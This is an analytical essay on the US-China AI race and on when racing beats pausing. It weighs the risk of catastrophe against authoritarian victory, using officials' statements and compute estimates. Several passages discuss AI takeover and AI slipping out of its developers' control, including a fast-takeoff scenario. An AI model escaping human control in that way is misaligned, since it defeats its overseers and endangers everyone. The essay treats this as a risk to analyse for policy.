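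Whether they are right depends partly on v, the value each government places on the other's victory. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the threshold between the two situations is 0.61 when a racing winner has a 15 per cent risk of losing control. If that risk is 50 per cent, racing against a pausing rival raises the risk of catastrophe by about 41 percentage points and lowers the risk of the rival's victory by 32, so the threshold falls to about −0.3. Governments that fear losing control as much as Katzke and Futerman do could therefore cooperate even if each thought the other's victory slightly worse than catastrophe. Governments that agree with Aschenbrenner that the danger is manageable would need a much more favourable view of each other's victory to cooperate.

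Another objection is that the United States might not use its lead to stop China. One online commentator asks how Americans would spend a year in which they had AGI and China didn't. They could hack or bomb Chinese projects, buy China off, or enjoy the economic growth until China caught up. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and it did not use that time to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. If it let a lead in AI pass in the same way, racing would only have postponed much of the danger. If three quarters of the 20 points of victory risk averted in the earlier example were only postponed, the break-even value would fall from 0.75 to 0.

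Aschenbrenner has thought about this more than most advocates of racing, since he wants America to use its lead to "enforce safety norms on the rest of the world". But enforcing those norms means being ready to act against a nuclear power that refuses them. The more his plan relies on this threat, the more the risk of war counts against racing.

Critics have also attacked Aschenbrenner's forecasts. In the Lawfare article *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) argued that the case for AGI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Aschenbrenner had a financial interest in being believed, because he had founded an investment firm focused on AGI (Axios, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, 2024). Doubts about the date carry less weight now that progress has accelerated so much that many of the people building AI want to slow it down. In any case,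 a later date would have been a reason to delay a government project, but would have had little effect on how bad a Chinese victory would be.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum raises the question of what superintelligence would do to liberty in Western countries, which are unlikely to stay as they are. Aschenbrenner warns that liberty would not survive a Chinese victory, but he doesn't discuss this question. If an American victory also left people much less free, it would be worth less than 1, and the gap between the two victories would be smaller than his language suggests. He can point to his hope that the American system would let "radically different values" flourish. He says he values democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are and wants a society that can correct its mistakes. That is a good reason to fear permanent rule by any government, including an American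 one that no longer answered to voters.

### Government projects since 2024

The commission's members were still promoting their idea in February 2025, when vice chair Randall Schriver and commissioner Michael Kuiken discussed it with Axios (2025), which noted that neither the Trump administration nor Congress intended to regulate AI much. The commission then turned to other subjects. None of its six hearings in 2025 was about AI, nor were any of the twelve chapters in that year's report.

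Other writers worked on how a government project might operate. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), based on a 12-month investigation, claims that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab, and warns that a national project would be hard to set up and secure. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes seven safety features for a project under direct government control, but notes that AI development still happens mainly in private companies with little oversight.

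The Genesis Mission has been the closest thing to an official Manhattan Project for AI. Trump created it by executive order in November 2025 and compared it with the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. It directs the Department of Energy to build an AI platform for scientific research using the national laboratories' computers and data, but it does not merge the AI companies or put superintelligence under government command.

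Private investors have provided money on the scale Aschenbrenner expected from the state. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* describes Stargate, a private data center venture, as a step towards the project he had called for. At their peaks, the Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost 0.4 per cent of US economic output, equivalent to about $100 billion a year today. Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google together made at least $350 billion of AI capital investments in 2025, compared with less than $40 billion for China's main cloud companies, according to figures cited by Luong.

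In late 2026, private companies still build America's most advanced models and set their own pace. Aschenbrenner's forecast could still come true, since he expected the mood in Washington to turn somber around 2026 or 2027 and the government project to be under way sometime between late 2026 and 2028.

Money is no longer a strong reason for the state to step in, but security still is. If Chinese intelligence could copy a crash program's work, the program would do little or nothing to reduce the risk of a Chinese victory, whether companies or the government ran it. Aschenbrenner himself wanted the labs secured first.

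## Officials and commentators who say defeat would be final

Aschenbrenner and the congressional commission each proposed a program for staying ahead of China. Politicians and commentators have mostly given short warnings about what would happen if America lost, and a few of these sound as if nothing could be worse.

### Andreessen's "single greatest risk"

Andreessen (2023) wrote in *Why AI Will Save the World* that the "single greatest risk of AI" is that China wins global dominance in it and the West does not. He published the essay that June because, he told a podcast, a "hysterical freakout" about AI had reached Washington (reported in Shin (2023), *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*). He wanted lawmakers to let companies build AI as fast and aggressively as they could.

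Before turning to China, Andreessen considers five other risks of AI and rejects four: that it will kill everyone, ruin society, cause mass unemployment or produce crippling inequality. He accepts the fifth, that AI will help bad people do bad things, but thinks existing laws and defensive uses of AI can deal with it. He calls the fear of extinction a "category error", arguing that AI is code that people own and control and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. He adds that people who fear extinction cannot name a test that would prove them wrong.

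He dismisses four of the five risks, so the greatest one left need not be very great. He expects a victorious China to spread AI for controlling populations through its 5G networks, its foreign loans and apps such as TikTok, until a "much darker" vision displaces the Western way of life. People would survive that, and a reader could share his fear and still put v, the value of authoritarian victory, at 0.7. In his view racing adds nothing to the risk of catastrophe, so any v below 1 is low enough to justify it. He might well want AI developed just as fast if China had none, because he calls developing and spreading the technology a moral obligation.

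He writes elsewhere that to stop AI from spreading, a world government would have to monitor every computer, and then "we would not have a society left to protect". He doesn't compare this tyranny with worldwide Chinese rule, but if he judged both by the same standard, he would have to put v close to 0.

Andreessen's argument against the risk of extinction is weak, because a program doesn't have to be alive, or to want anything in the human sense, to pursue an aim its developers did not intend. The critic Alan Jacobs, in notes on the essay, pointed out that language models were already doing things their makers had not planned, such as inventing court rulings. If Andreessen is wrong about this, he would have to justify developing AI at full speed by arguing either that the added risk is real but small, or that a Chinese victory would be far worse than his essay suggests.

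"We cannot let China win" can therefore express two different beliefs. Suppose two senators agree that racing takes 10 percentage points off the risk of a Chinese victory. Senator Adams thinks it adds half a point to the risk of catastrophe, so her break-even value is 0.95 and a mild dislike of Chinese dominance is enough to justify racing. Senator Brown thinks it adds 15 points, so his break-even value is −0.5 and he has to believe that a Chinese victory would be worse than catastrophe. They can give the same speech and vote the same way. Convincing evidence that AI is dangerous might change Adams's vote, but Brown already accepts that it is. Listeners can tell them apart only by what they say about the danger of AI.

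### Vance on whether America could pause

In May 2025, New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President JD Vance whether the US government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, and asked whether Americans would end up "enslaved" to AI controlled by China if America paused and China did not.

Many people would rank slavery close to death, or below it, but Vance was asking a question and had not ruled out a pause. Suppose carrying on meant a 40 per cent risk of losing control, and pausing meant an 80 per cent chance of China winning. On a scale where losing control is 0 and avoiding both outcomes is 1, the two choices would be equally good if Chinese rule were valued at 1 − 40/80, or 0.5. If the risk of losing control were 80 per cent, that break-even value would be 0. Someone unsure of those probabilities could therefore honestly answer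 "I don't know" with almost any view of Chinese rule.

Vance also assumed that China would keep control of its AI while America lost control of its own. If China lost control too, nobody would be enslaved to Beijing. He was unsure what China would do during an American pause, and a verified agreement would largely resolve that doubt.

By September 2026 Vance sounded less worried. He rejected calls for a slowdown, told Americans they "should not be scared" and called the AI companies' requests for regulation a "Trojan horse" (Sunil, 2026, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*). Andreessen had made much the same accusation in 2023, when he compared executives who wanted AI regulation to the bootleggers who profited from Prohibition. A company may well want rules that hurt its competitors and still be right that its product is dangerous.

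Galbraith (2026), in *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, regards the vice president's half-skeptical attitude to AI as an act, and as a model for Republicans who want to move beyond Trump. If that's right, Vance's public statements are a poor guide to his beliefs. Taken at face value, they show that he took the danger seriously in 2025 without deciding what to do about it, and played it down in 2026. Neither position required him to think that Chinese rule would be worse than catastrophe.

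### Bessent's "nothing else would matter"

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who negotiates with China about AI, has used the most extreme language of any senior official. At a Wall Street Journal event in April 2026, he praised Anthropic's Mythos model as a step that would keep America ahead and dismissed a suggestion that China was catching up fast (Miami Herald's *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*).

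In the 23 June speech in which he called China getting ahead the biggest risk, he also said the Chinese were willing to discuss AI "because we are ahead", according to Seth. Amodei, too, wants a lead partly for bargaining. Both see a lead as useful for getting talks, which would be an odd reason to value it if the contest ended with one side losing everything.

Bessent used stronger words on 8 September, at an event hosted by Breitbart, a conservative news outlet that also published the original report. He said that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away from America on AI, and that there would be "no day after tomorrow" if it won. ChinaTechNews' *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) describes the setting. State lawmakers were restricting data centers at a record pace, and Senator Bernie Sanders had called for an immediate pause the week before. On the day Bessent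 spoke, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10 per cent. *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) connects Bessent's remark with Xi's visit to Washington, due later that month.

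If Bessent meant literally that nothing would matter after a Chinese victory, he was putting v at 0, equal to catastrophe. That would be an extraordinary view, but it still wouldn't make defeat worse than catastrophe. A general can say that nothing else matters if the war is lost and mean only that no other success would make up for losing, without thinking that the survivors would be better off dead. A Treasury secretary, who works on taxes, debt and trade, could easily mean the same.

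His behavior over the next month fits that milder meaning better. In New York in September he discussed rogue AI agents with the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, so he doesn't treat loss of control as imaginary. They also discussed the danger of terrorists or other groups using AI for cyber or biological attacks. On 3 October he complained to Axios of "alarmism without solutions" and said that the people at the labs had to accept responsibility for the risks. When the interviewer brought up executives who were asking for regulation, he replied, "Well, then they should slow down." Stan (2026), in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*, quotes these remarks and his insistence that America "cannot lose our lead".

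He may have meant the advice as a taunt. Still, Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, whose leaders had called for a slowdown, build most of America's most advanced models. If all three had followed his advice, America might have lost much of its lead. In the same interview he warned that Chinese models can be 80 or 90 per cent as powerful as American ones. If he believed that losing the lead would be the end of everything, he should have been reluctant to joke about giving it up, especially when it was that small.

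Bessent most likely thinks that defeat would be very bad and that the danger from AI is real but manageable. He has never given figures, but if racing raises the risk of catastrophe by 3 percentage points and lowers the risk of a Chinese victory by 20, the break-even value is 0.85, and he could support racing while thinking extinction far worse than Chinese dominance. If he privately accepted Hubinger's estimate and thought that racing caused most of the danger, then to support racing he would need either a much more negative view of Chinese rule or a strong belief that racing prevents it.

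### Trump's denials

Trump is easier to interpret because he talks about the danger directly. Reporters in Ireland heard him say "whoever wins AI wins" on 13 September and asked him later that day whether he was trying to minimize the risks. He answered "I'm not downplaying" and predicted that AI would be "more good than bad, but by a lot", according to Superville and Tang. The next day he called the recent concerns a "hoax" and efforts to limit AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" (Global News' *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a “hoax”* (2026)).

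Someone who expects far more good than bad could still allow a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe, though presumably not while calling the concern a hoax. Trump also said that winning would help to deal with the risks. If so, racing reduces the risk of both catastrophe and defeat, and even a slight preference for an American victory is enough to justify it.

Trump's description of defeat is also fairly mild. In a CBS interview around the start of November, he said "I don't mind guardrails" but added that he did not want regulation to leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, which he claimed had no such restrictions. Garekar reports that China is pursuing its own governance of AI. If Chinese companies also have to follow rules, American rules would reduce the US lead by less than Trump supposes.

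He has accepted mild checks before. In May 2026 he signed an order asking companies to voluntarily share advanced models with the government before release. Less than two weeks earlier he had put off a similar order, saying he didn't want to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead". A news report republished by the Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026) describes both decisions. The delay suggests that he weighs safety measures against the lead case by case, even if the lead matters more to him.

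Denying the danger keeps Trump's position simple, but it makes his whole policy depend on one factual belief. After a serious accident, Bessent could admit that AI was more dangerous than he had thought and still argue that a Chinese victory would be worse. Trump has not made that argument, so if an accident changed his mind, he would have to make a new case for racing or slow down.

### Members of Congress and critics of pacing

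Senator Jim Banks comes close to describing an authoritarian victory in the full sense. At a Breitbart event in March 2026, he warned that if the Chinese win, "they'll seize the moment and dominate us" (Office of Sen. Jim Banks' *Sen. Banks on AI* (2026)). In June, he and Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, discussed export controls on AI technology at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank. Banks called the contest a "moral race", and Mast said that AI could create either a superhero or a supervillain (Quaggin's *US ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest* (2026)).

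Mast's own example had much lower stakes. He argued that even six days matter, because a country that has a new model first can use it to find and repair holes in its own computer systems, while a country that gets it six days late may find that its rival has used the holes to attack. That is a good argument for wanting to be first. But countries recover from cyberattacks, even severe ones, and Mast doesn't supply the several further steps needed to turn a six-day advantage into permanent rule.

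Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, wants "some guardrails" so that AI "doesn't run away", which is more than Trump concedes. According to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), Johnson also said in mid-September that America would lose its competitive edge under a moratorium and that the companies could regulate themselves. He has called the loss of that edge a national security threat, but that is far from claiming the loss would be final.

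Leavy, who calls slowing down "painful self-sabotage", gives the clearest account among commentators of how pacing might help China. He writes that a country can win either by owning the models everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first, and he thinks Amodei's plan endangers both. Users downloaded Qwen, a Chinese family of models that anyone can modify, three billion times in six months, and Leavy fears that developing countries will come to depend on Chinese technology.

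Leavy describes two kinds of victory, and losing one would be much worse than losing the other. A country that loses the market for freely available models loses money and influence, but it can release better models the next year. Superintelligence might give the winner a lasting advantage. The two aims also conflict, since an American company that publishes its best model gives it to Chinese developers as well. Andreessen has the same problem, because he wants no barriers to open models and also wants to keep China from winning. Both writers mainly claim that pacing would make a Chinese victory more likely, and neither argues that such a victory would be worse than catastrophe. Leavy's two routes to winning offer little to a reader who doubts that AI can be kept under control.

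Chinese experts in Qi's article dismiss the American dispute over speed as a false one because both sides want to contain China. Amodei and Trump do share that aim, but if AI might escape human control, how fast Americans build it also matters a great deal to China.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September, two weeks after he called the concerns a hoax, Trump signed an accord with six AI companies that committed them to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The same day he ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the audits are to be internal and external, and that the White House was considering making the commitments binding.

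If Trump were certain that nothing could go wrong, he would have no safety reason to want audits, but he had political reasons. AI was a major issue in an election year, and he was defending data centers that politicians in both parties were distancing themselves from. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) shows that he presented the safety pact and his support for data centers together. The accord is therefore only weak evidence that he had come to take the danger more seriously.

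The accord is no evidence of how bad he thinks defeat would be. It doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI, so America should lose little or none of its lead by signing it. A person could sign it for a small gain in safety whether they put v at −10 or at 0.9. The accord would be more informative if the White House turned it into law and let auditors delay a release, because someone would then have to decide how much of the lead to give up for a safer model.

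### The incident channel and the dialogue with China

The same test applies to Washington's dealings with Beijing. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to hold formal talks on AI, and in September they agreed to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. The details were apparently still open in early October, when Axios reported that the United States planned to propose a warning system. Trump had just said he didn't want an AI safety deal with China.

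Bessent gave the fullest account on 10 November, in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the two governments had set up a dialogue on "super intelligence" in which they would exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, and that he expected each to alert the other to serious incidents. He spoke of "keeping human judgement firmly in command of the technology". ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that he made no commitment to slow down.

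In September he spoke to Breitbart's guests, who had come to hear how America would beat China. The committee exists to improve relations between the two countries, and China's ambassador, Xie Feng, also spoke at its event. A politician naturally stresses rivalry to Breitbart's audience and responsibility to the committee's, so neither speech should count as his settled opinion. The dialogue is better evidence because it commits officials to act.

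The dialogue confirms that Bessent does not share Trump's view that the danger is a hoax, since governments have little reason to set up alerts for incidents they consider impossible. It is also hard to reconcile with a literal belief that there would be no day after tomorrow, though less so than it first appears. Suppose that exchanging test methods cuts the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point but raises the risk of a Chinese victory by half a point, because it helps Chinese developers build more reliable models. The exchange is then worthwhile for anyone who puts v above 1 − 1/0.5, or −1, which includes an official who thinks Chinese rule would be somewhat worse than extinction.

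An agreement to slow down would be a much harder test of Bessent's position. If it cut the risk of catastrophe by 5 points but let China catch up and raised the risk of a Chinese victory by 10 points, he could support it only if he assigned v a value above 0.5. He has told American companies that they may slow down if they are worried, but he has not offered China a slowdown on America's behalf.

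## How likely a rival's lead is to become permanent rule

When Bessent or Banks warns of a Chinese victory, a lead in AI and lasting domination of the world sound like a single event. For a lead to turn into permanent rule, five things have to happen in turn:

1. China takes the lead in AI.
2. China keeps control of its AI.
3. The lead becomes a decisive advantage.
4. China uses that advantage to dominate other states.
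5. The dominance lasts.

Racing mainly affects whether China takes the lead, so its value depends on how often the rest would follow.

### A worked example

This example assumes that racing cuts the chance of a Chinese lead by 40 percentage points, which is generous. The probabilities below are invented, and each assumes that everything listed above it has happened.

| What happens after China takes the lead | Probability |
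|---|---|
| China keeps control of its AI | 80% |
| The lead becomes a decisive advantage | 50% |
| China uses it to dominate other states | 50% |
| The dominance lasts | 50% |

Multiplying the four probabilities gives 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.1, so racing lowers the risk of permanent authoritarian rule by only 4 points. If it adds 5 points of catastrophe risk, the break-even value is 1 − 5/4 = −0.25, and a supporter of racing must think permanent Chinese rule is worse than catastrophe. Someone who assumed that every Chinese lead would become permanent would put the reduction at 40 points and the break-even value at 1 − 5/40, or about 0.88, and would conclude that a fairly mild dislike of Chinese rule was enough to justify racing.

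Dividing an event into enough steps and giving each a cautious probability can make any event look unlikely. If each of the four steps has a probability of 90 per cent, the combined probability is 66 per cent, racing reduces the risk of authoritarian victory by 26 percentage points, and the break-even value is 0.81. The steps also depend on one another, since a lead big enough to be decisive is more likely to last.

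A Chinese lead could also do harm without becoming permanent. In the example, 28 of the 40 points are cases in which China leads and controls its AI but never establishes permanent rule. If those worlds are worth 0.95 on average, preventing them is worth 28 × 0.05 = 1.4 points, and the break-even value of permanent rule rises to 0.1. If they are worth only 0.8, preventing them is worth 5.6 points, which outweighs the added risk of catastrophe no matter how permanent rule is valued. At that value, an advocate of racing doesn't need the claim about permanence. But rating those worlds at 0.8 means being willing to accept a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe to avoid a Chinese lead that might end in a few years.

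### The gap between American and Chinese models

American companies are ahead by two to nine months, depending on the measure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared downloadable models with the best proprietary models on sale. As of 3 December, the leading downloadable model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until the next release.

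Other measurements show a longer gap. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about 8 months behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on tests of GLM-5.3, another Chinese model, on hacking and related skills. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind at release by Raschka's measure, but in government tests it performed well below the best recent models at cyber tasks, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). A model can evidently catch up on general benchmarks while staying behind on an ability that matters in a conflict.

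All these tests compare released models, and Raschka points out that a laboratory may have reached the same score earlier in private. The AI Futures Project estimates the American lead in raw capability at about 4 to 8 months.

The best argument that China could overtake the United States in AI is that it lacks only computing power. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, writes that China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, against roughly 200 in the United States, and has more AI researchers and a better-coordinated effort to put AI to work in the economy. Wang therefore used to think that China would probably win in the long run, but he changed his mind over the past year because the gap in computing power keeps widening. He expects Chinese chips to take at least another decade to come close to the leading American ones.

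### Forethought's case that America can afford to slow down

In October 2026 Parrack, writing for the research organization Forethought, asked whether pacing AI development would make the United States lose its advantage over China. Companies might, for example, cap the computing power they use for frontier research while they keep selling and using AI. Parrack assumes that pacing is a good idea on safety grounds and looks only at national security.

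Parrack argues that America's real advantage over China is computing power, of which it has about nine times as much. Its models are only a few months ahead, but its lead in computing power is worth several years. Part of the benefit is faster research. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this makes its research only about 1.9 times as fast, close to the square root of 3.5, when the two labs' models are equally good, because experiments run side by side teach less than the same number run one after another. The United States could therefore give up some of its lead to work on safety and security, then match China's research speed with a fraction of its own computing power. Or it could devote twice as much computing power as China to research, pull further ahead, and still have plenty left for other purposes.

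The rest of the benefit comes from using the models. Even if the two countries' AI were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers in its economy and armed forces as China. If China put half of its one unit of computing power into research and an American lab matched it, the United States would have 8.5 of its nine units left for everything else and China would have 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. If three American labs each matched the Chinese effort, the ratio would still be 15 to 1.

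Pacing might not slow America down. OpenAI has lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and Parrack thinks a steadier pace could avoid some of these setbacks. It would also give American companies time to improve their security.

Parrack considers three ways the argument could fail. China might pool its computing power when the United States can't, export controls might fail after America has slowed down, or the United States might lose its lead by accident.

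Pooling is a serious possibility. If China's leading lab has less than two sevenths of the country's computing power, a national project using all of that power would have more than the leading American lab, despite the nine-to-one ratio. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* similarly argues that "concentrated capabilities" matter more than national totals. It estimates that China has enough chips to match a training run on about 100,000 of them, and possibly to keep pace as American clusters grow to 300,000 or 500,000. But it also expects a single frontier model to need millions of chips by 2030 if current trends continue, which would be much harder for China to supply. The United States could pool its own computing power in response, but persuading rival companies to do so might take months that it had already used up by pacing.

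China's own factories are unlikely to make export controls irrelevant soon. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* expects SMIC, China's main chipmaker, to still be catching up in 2027 and 2028, the years the group considers crucial. The greater danger is that Washington relaxes the controls or fails to stop smuggling. Washington could tighten them again, but it couldn't take back chips already in Chinese data centers.

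The AI Futures Project responds to concerns about accidentally losing the lead by saying that America could speed up again if Chinese dominance seemed imminent. This works if American officials can see what Chinese labs are doing in private and if a country that has fallen behind can recover.

If Parrack is right, racing averts much less than 40 points of victory risk. If racing cuts the chance of a Chinese lead by 5 points, and a lead has a one-in-ten chance of becoming permanent rule, racing averts half a point of victory risk. If it also adds 5 points of catastrophe risk, the break-even value falls to −9.

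However, America may need a longer slowdown than it can risk. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15 per cent cap on the computing power used to make models more capable, starting in January 2027, would delay the period of explosive AI progress by about a year. They think this would most likely be too little to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to arrange something more durable. Parrack's argument that a year of caution would sacrifice little doesn't establish that a year would be enough.

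### Obedient AI abroad and disobedient AI at home

China can't rule the world with an AI that it doesn't control. Yet people who favor racing often describe Chinese AI as a perfectly obedient weapon while admitting that American AI may escape its makers. This contradiction is behind Bauschard's complaint about Amodei's September essay. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to make factories, alliances and armies irrelevant.

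The objection applies to anyone who counts the risk of misalignment only for America. If full-speed development has a 75 per cent chance of ending in AI takeover, as in the AI Futures Project's example, a Chinese project moving as fast should face similar odds. China would then have a 25 per cent chance of keeping control, instead of 80 per cent. In the worked example, the chance that a Chinese lead becomes permanent rule would drop from 10 per cent to about 3 per cent. With 5 percentage points of added catastrophe risk, the break-even value would be −3.

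Amodei answers this in the sentence that Bauschard quotes. He says that Chinese projects would run alignment risks and could dominate democracies militarily even if they avoided those risks, and it is consistent to fear both possibilities.

But the two possibilities affect the case for racing differently. Suppose racing lowers the chance of a Chinese lead by 40 percentage points and raises the chance of an American lead by the same amount. If projects in both countries have a 20 per cent chance of losing control, racing removes 8 points of catastrophe risk from Chinese projects and adds 8 from American ones, so any extra risk from hurrying is a net increase. If Chinese projects have a 50 per cent chance of losing control and American ones 20, racing removes 20 points and adds 8, a net reduction of 12. That would be a strong reason to race, though it has nothing to do with authoritarian rule.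 Greater carelessness among Chinese developers would also make a Chinese victory less likely, since China would keep control in 20 of those 40 points instead of 32.

Amodei's reply therefore holds only if American developers are safer than Chinese ones and stay safer while racing. If hurrying raised the American risk from 20 per cent to 50, the 12-point benefit would disappear.

China and America face the same technical problem in controlling AI, so evidence that control is hard should make people more afraid of catastrophe and less afraid of Chinese rule. If control turns out to be easy, China will probably manage it too, perhaps by copying American methods, but racing will then add little risk of catastrophe.

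### Whether a lead would be decisive

Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of a year or two could decide a war. Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, gives another reason to think a lead would be decisive, from Chris Brose, president of the defense company Anduril. When the Soviet Union pulled ahead in missiles, the United States could catch up by building more. But AI helps to build better AI, so the country in front improves faster, and Brose thinks a country that loses the lead might never regain it. His company sells AI-driven weapons, which is a reason to treat his view with caution, but the mechanism he describes is credible enough to have worried Amodei too.

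A country's lead grows if its research goes faster than its rival's. If it is six months ahead and its research goes 1.5 times as fast, then after a year it has made 18 months of progress at the rival's pace, while the rival has made 12, so the lead has doubled to a year. If both go equally fast, the lead stays at six months unless the rival shrinks it by copying.

So far there is little sign of a runaway lead. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that downloadable models were six to ten months behind the best models at the start of 2025 and four to seven months behind in a more recent analysis, The Decoder reports. The gap shrank even though AI did a growing share of AI research in that time. It might not shrink for much longer, since companies can keep their best models private. Progress has also sped up, so a five-month gap now represents a larger difference in ability than it did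 in 2025.

If Brose is right that a lead compounds, it also becomes harder for China to overtake the United States. The United States is ahead today, so its lead should grow every month. China could then get ahead only through theft, an American halt, or an advance that made the existing lead irrelevant. If leads don't compound, China is more likely to get ahead but less likely to stay there. It would be inconsistent to think China is likely both to take the lead and to keep it without explaining how it would overcome the advantage Brose describes.

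Scott Alexander doubts that AI is a race. In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, he notes that electricity made Thomas Edison rich, but Edison's descendants don't rule the world, and every developed country now has electricity. Cars and computers spread in much the same way. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or didn't, whereas a country without stealth bombers still had planes that were only slightly less stealthy. He thinks AI resembles the bombers unless it starts improving itself so fast that a country six months behind faces a rival with fusion power and starships.

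He wrote this while Joe Biden was president, and was skeptical that AI of that time could improve itself so quickly. Since then AI has taken on much of the work of building its successors. But there are also possibilities between electricity and starships overnight. In the AI Futures Project's worked example, going from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything takes 18 months at full speed. A country six months behind would still have a third of the way to go when its rival finished. That gap might be enough to lose a war, but the weaker side would have very capable AI to defend itself with.

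Alexander's argument is also a reason to doubt that China would control such an AI. If AI went from slightly superhuman to godlike in one night, nobody would have time to find and fix its faults at each stage, and he thinks it would almost certainly stop doing what its makers wanted. A faster takeoff would make a lead more decisive, but it would also make the leader less likely to keep control of the AI. Brose's argument is strongest if takeoff lasts a year or more, because that leaves time for testing while still letting a lead grow.

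Other critics doubt that having the best model matters so much. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* cites 2025 data from the programming tool Cursor, where the most-used model changed almost every month. Chinese models released around the Lunar New Year performed within a few per cent of the best American models at about a tenth of the price. When good models are cheap, countries that use them well have the advantage. This describes the commercial market accurately, but a government with a much stronger model might not sell it.

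Bauschard calls the step from a lead to military domination an "incomplete link chain", a term from competitive debating. Turning a better benchmark score into drones on a battlefield requires mined minerals, factories, trained engineers, supply lines and transport. His argument is strongest for leads of a few months, which leave little time to build. It is less reassuring about China than about most countries, because China already has the factories.

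The historical evidence is mixed. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* notes that large technological advantages have tended to come before dominance. But Roggeveen, of the Lowy Institute in Australia, doubts that coming second, third or fourth in nuclear weapons made much difference during the Cold War. He thinks AI is a race only if it is a "super weapon" greater than nuclear arms, and that it also matters whether the United States and China are in a struggle for survival or a long contest for advantage.

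Whether a lead becomes permanent also depends on how long the contest lasts. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* argues that Anthropic's *2028* paper wrongly assumes everything important will happen in the two years before transformative AI arrives. If countries take decades to absorb AI, as they did with electricity, a Chinese lead in 2028 would be one of many episodes in the contest.

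### Whether China would dominate other states

A country with a decisive advantage would have a strong reason to use it even if it didn't want an empire. Another country's AI might someday disable its nuclear command systems, and having better AI wouldn't remove that danger. The safest course would be to stop everyone else from building such AI. China could start by demanding inspections of foreign data centers and end up controlling foreign governments that refused. Aschenbrenner likewise doubts that anyone could resist using such power.

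The main objection to the idea that a lead would become permanent rule is that the United States didn't even stop the Soviet Union from building nuclear weapons while it alone had them, and ruling a rival takes much more than denying it one kind of weapon. A cautious Chinese leadership might also fear acting on an advantage that proved smaller than its advisers claimed, since a single surviving nuclear-armed submarine could destroy several cities.

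China's present aims also look more commercial than imperial, judging by Luong's account of its strategy. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes this emphasis partly to shortages and partly to Beijing's priorities. But a government's plans when it is behind are weak evidence of what it would do with power that no government has ever had. The 50 per cent in the worked example is a guess, and the figure could plausibly be anywhere from perhaps 20 to 80 per cent. At 20 per cent, the chance that a Chinese lead becomes permanent rule is 4 per cent and the break-even value is about −2.1. At 80 per cent, the chance is 16 per cent and the break-even value is 0.22.

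### How much "permanent" assumes

A regime that seems immovable can still be short-lived by the standards of human history. If it has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing each year, its chance of lasting 500 years is 0.99^500, or about 0.7 per cent.

| Chance of collapse each year | Survives 50 years | Survives 100 years | Survives 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 0.6% | Almost none |
| 1% | 61% | 37% | 0.7% |
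| 0.1% | 95% | 90% | 61% |
| 0.01% | 99.5% | 99% | 95% |

A regime has an even chance of lasting 500 years if its risk of falling is about 0.14 per cent a year, or one in 720. The Soviet Communist Party held power for 74 years and the Chinese one has held it for 77, so a yearly risk of 1 per cent, which gives an average life of a century, is a generous estimate for a dictatorship. Anyone who expects a Chinese victory to lead to permanent rule must therefore believe that AI would make dictatorship several times more stable than it has ever been.

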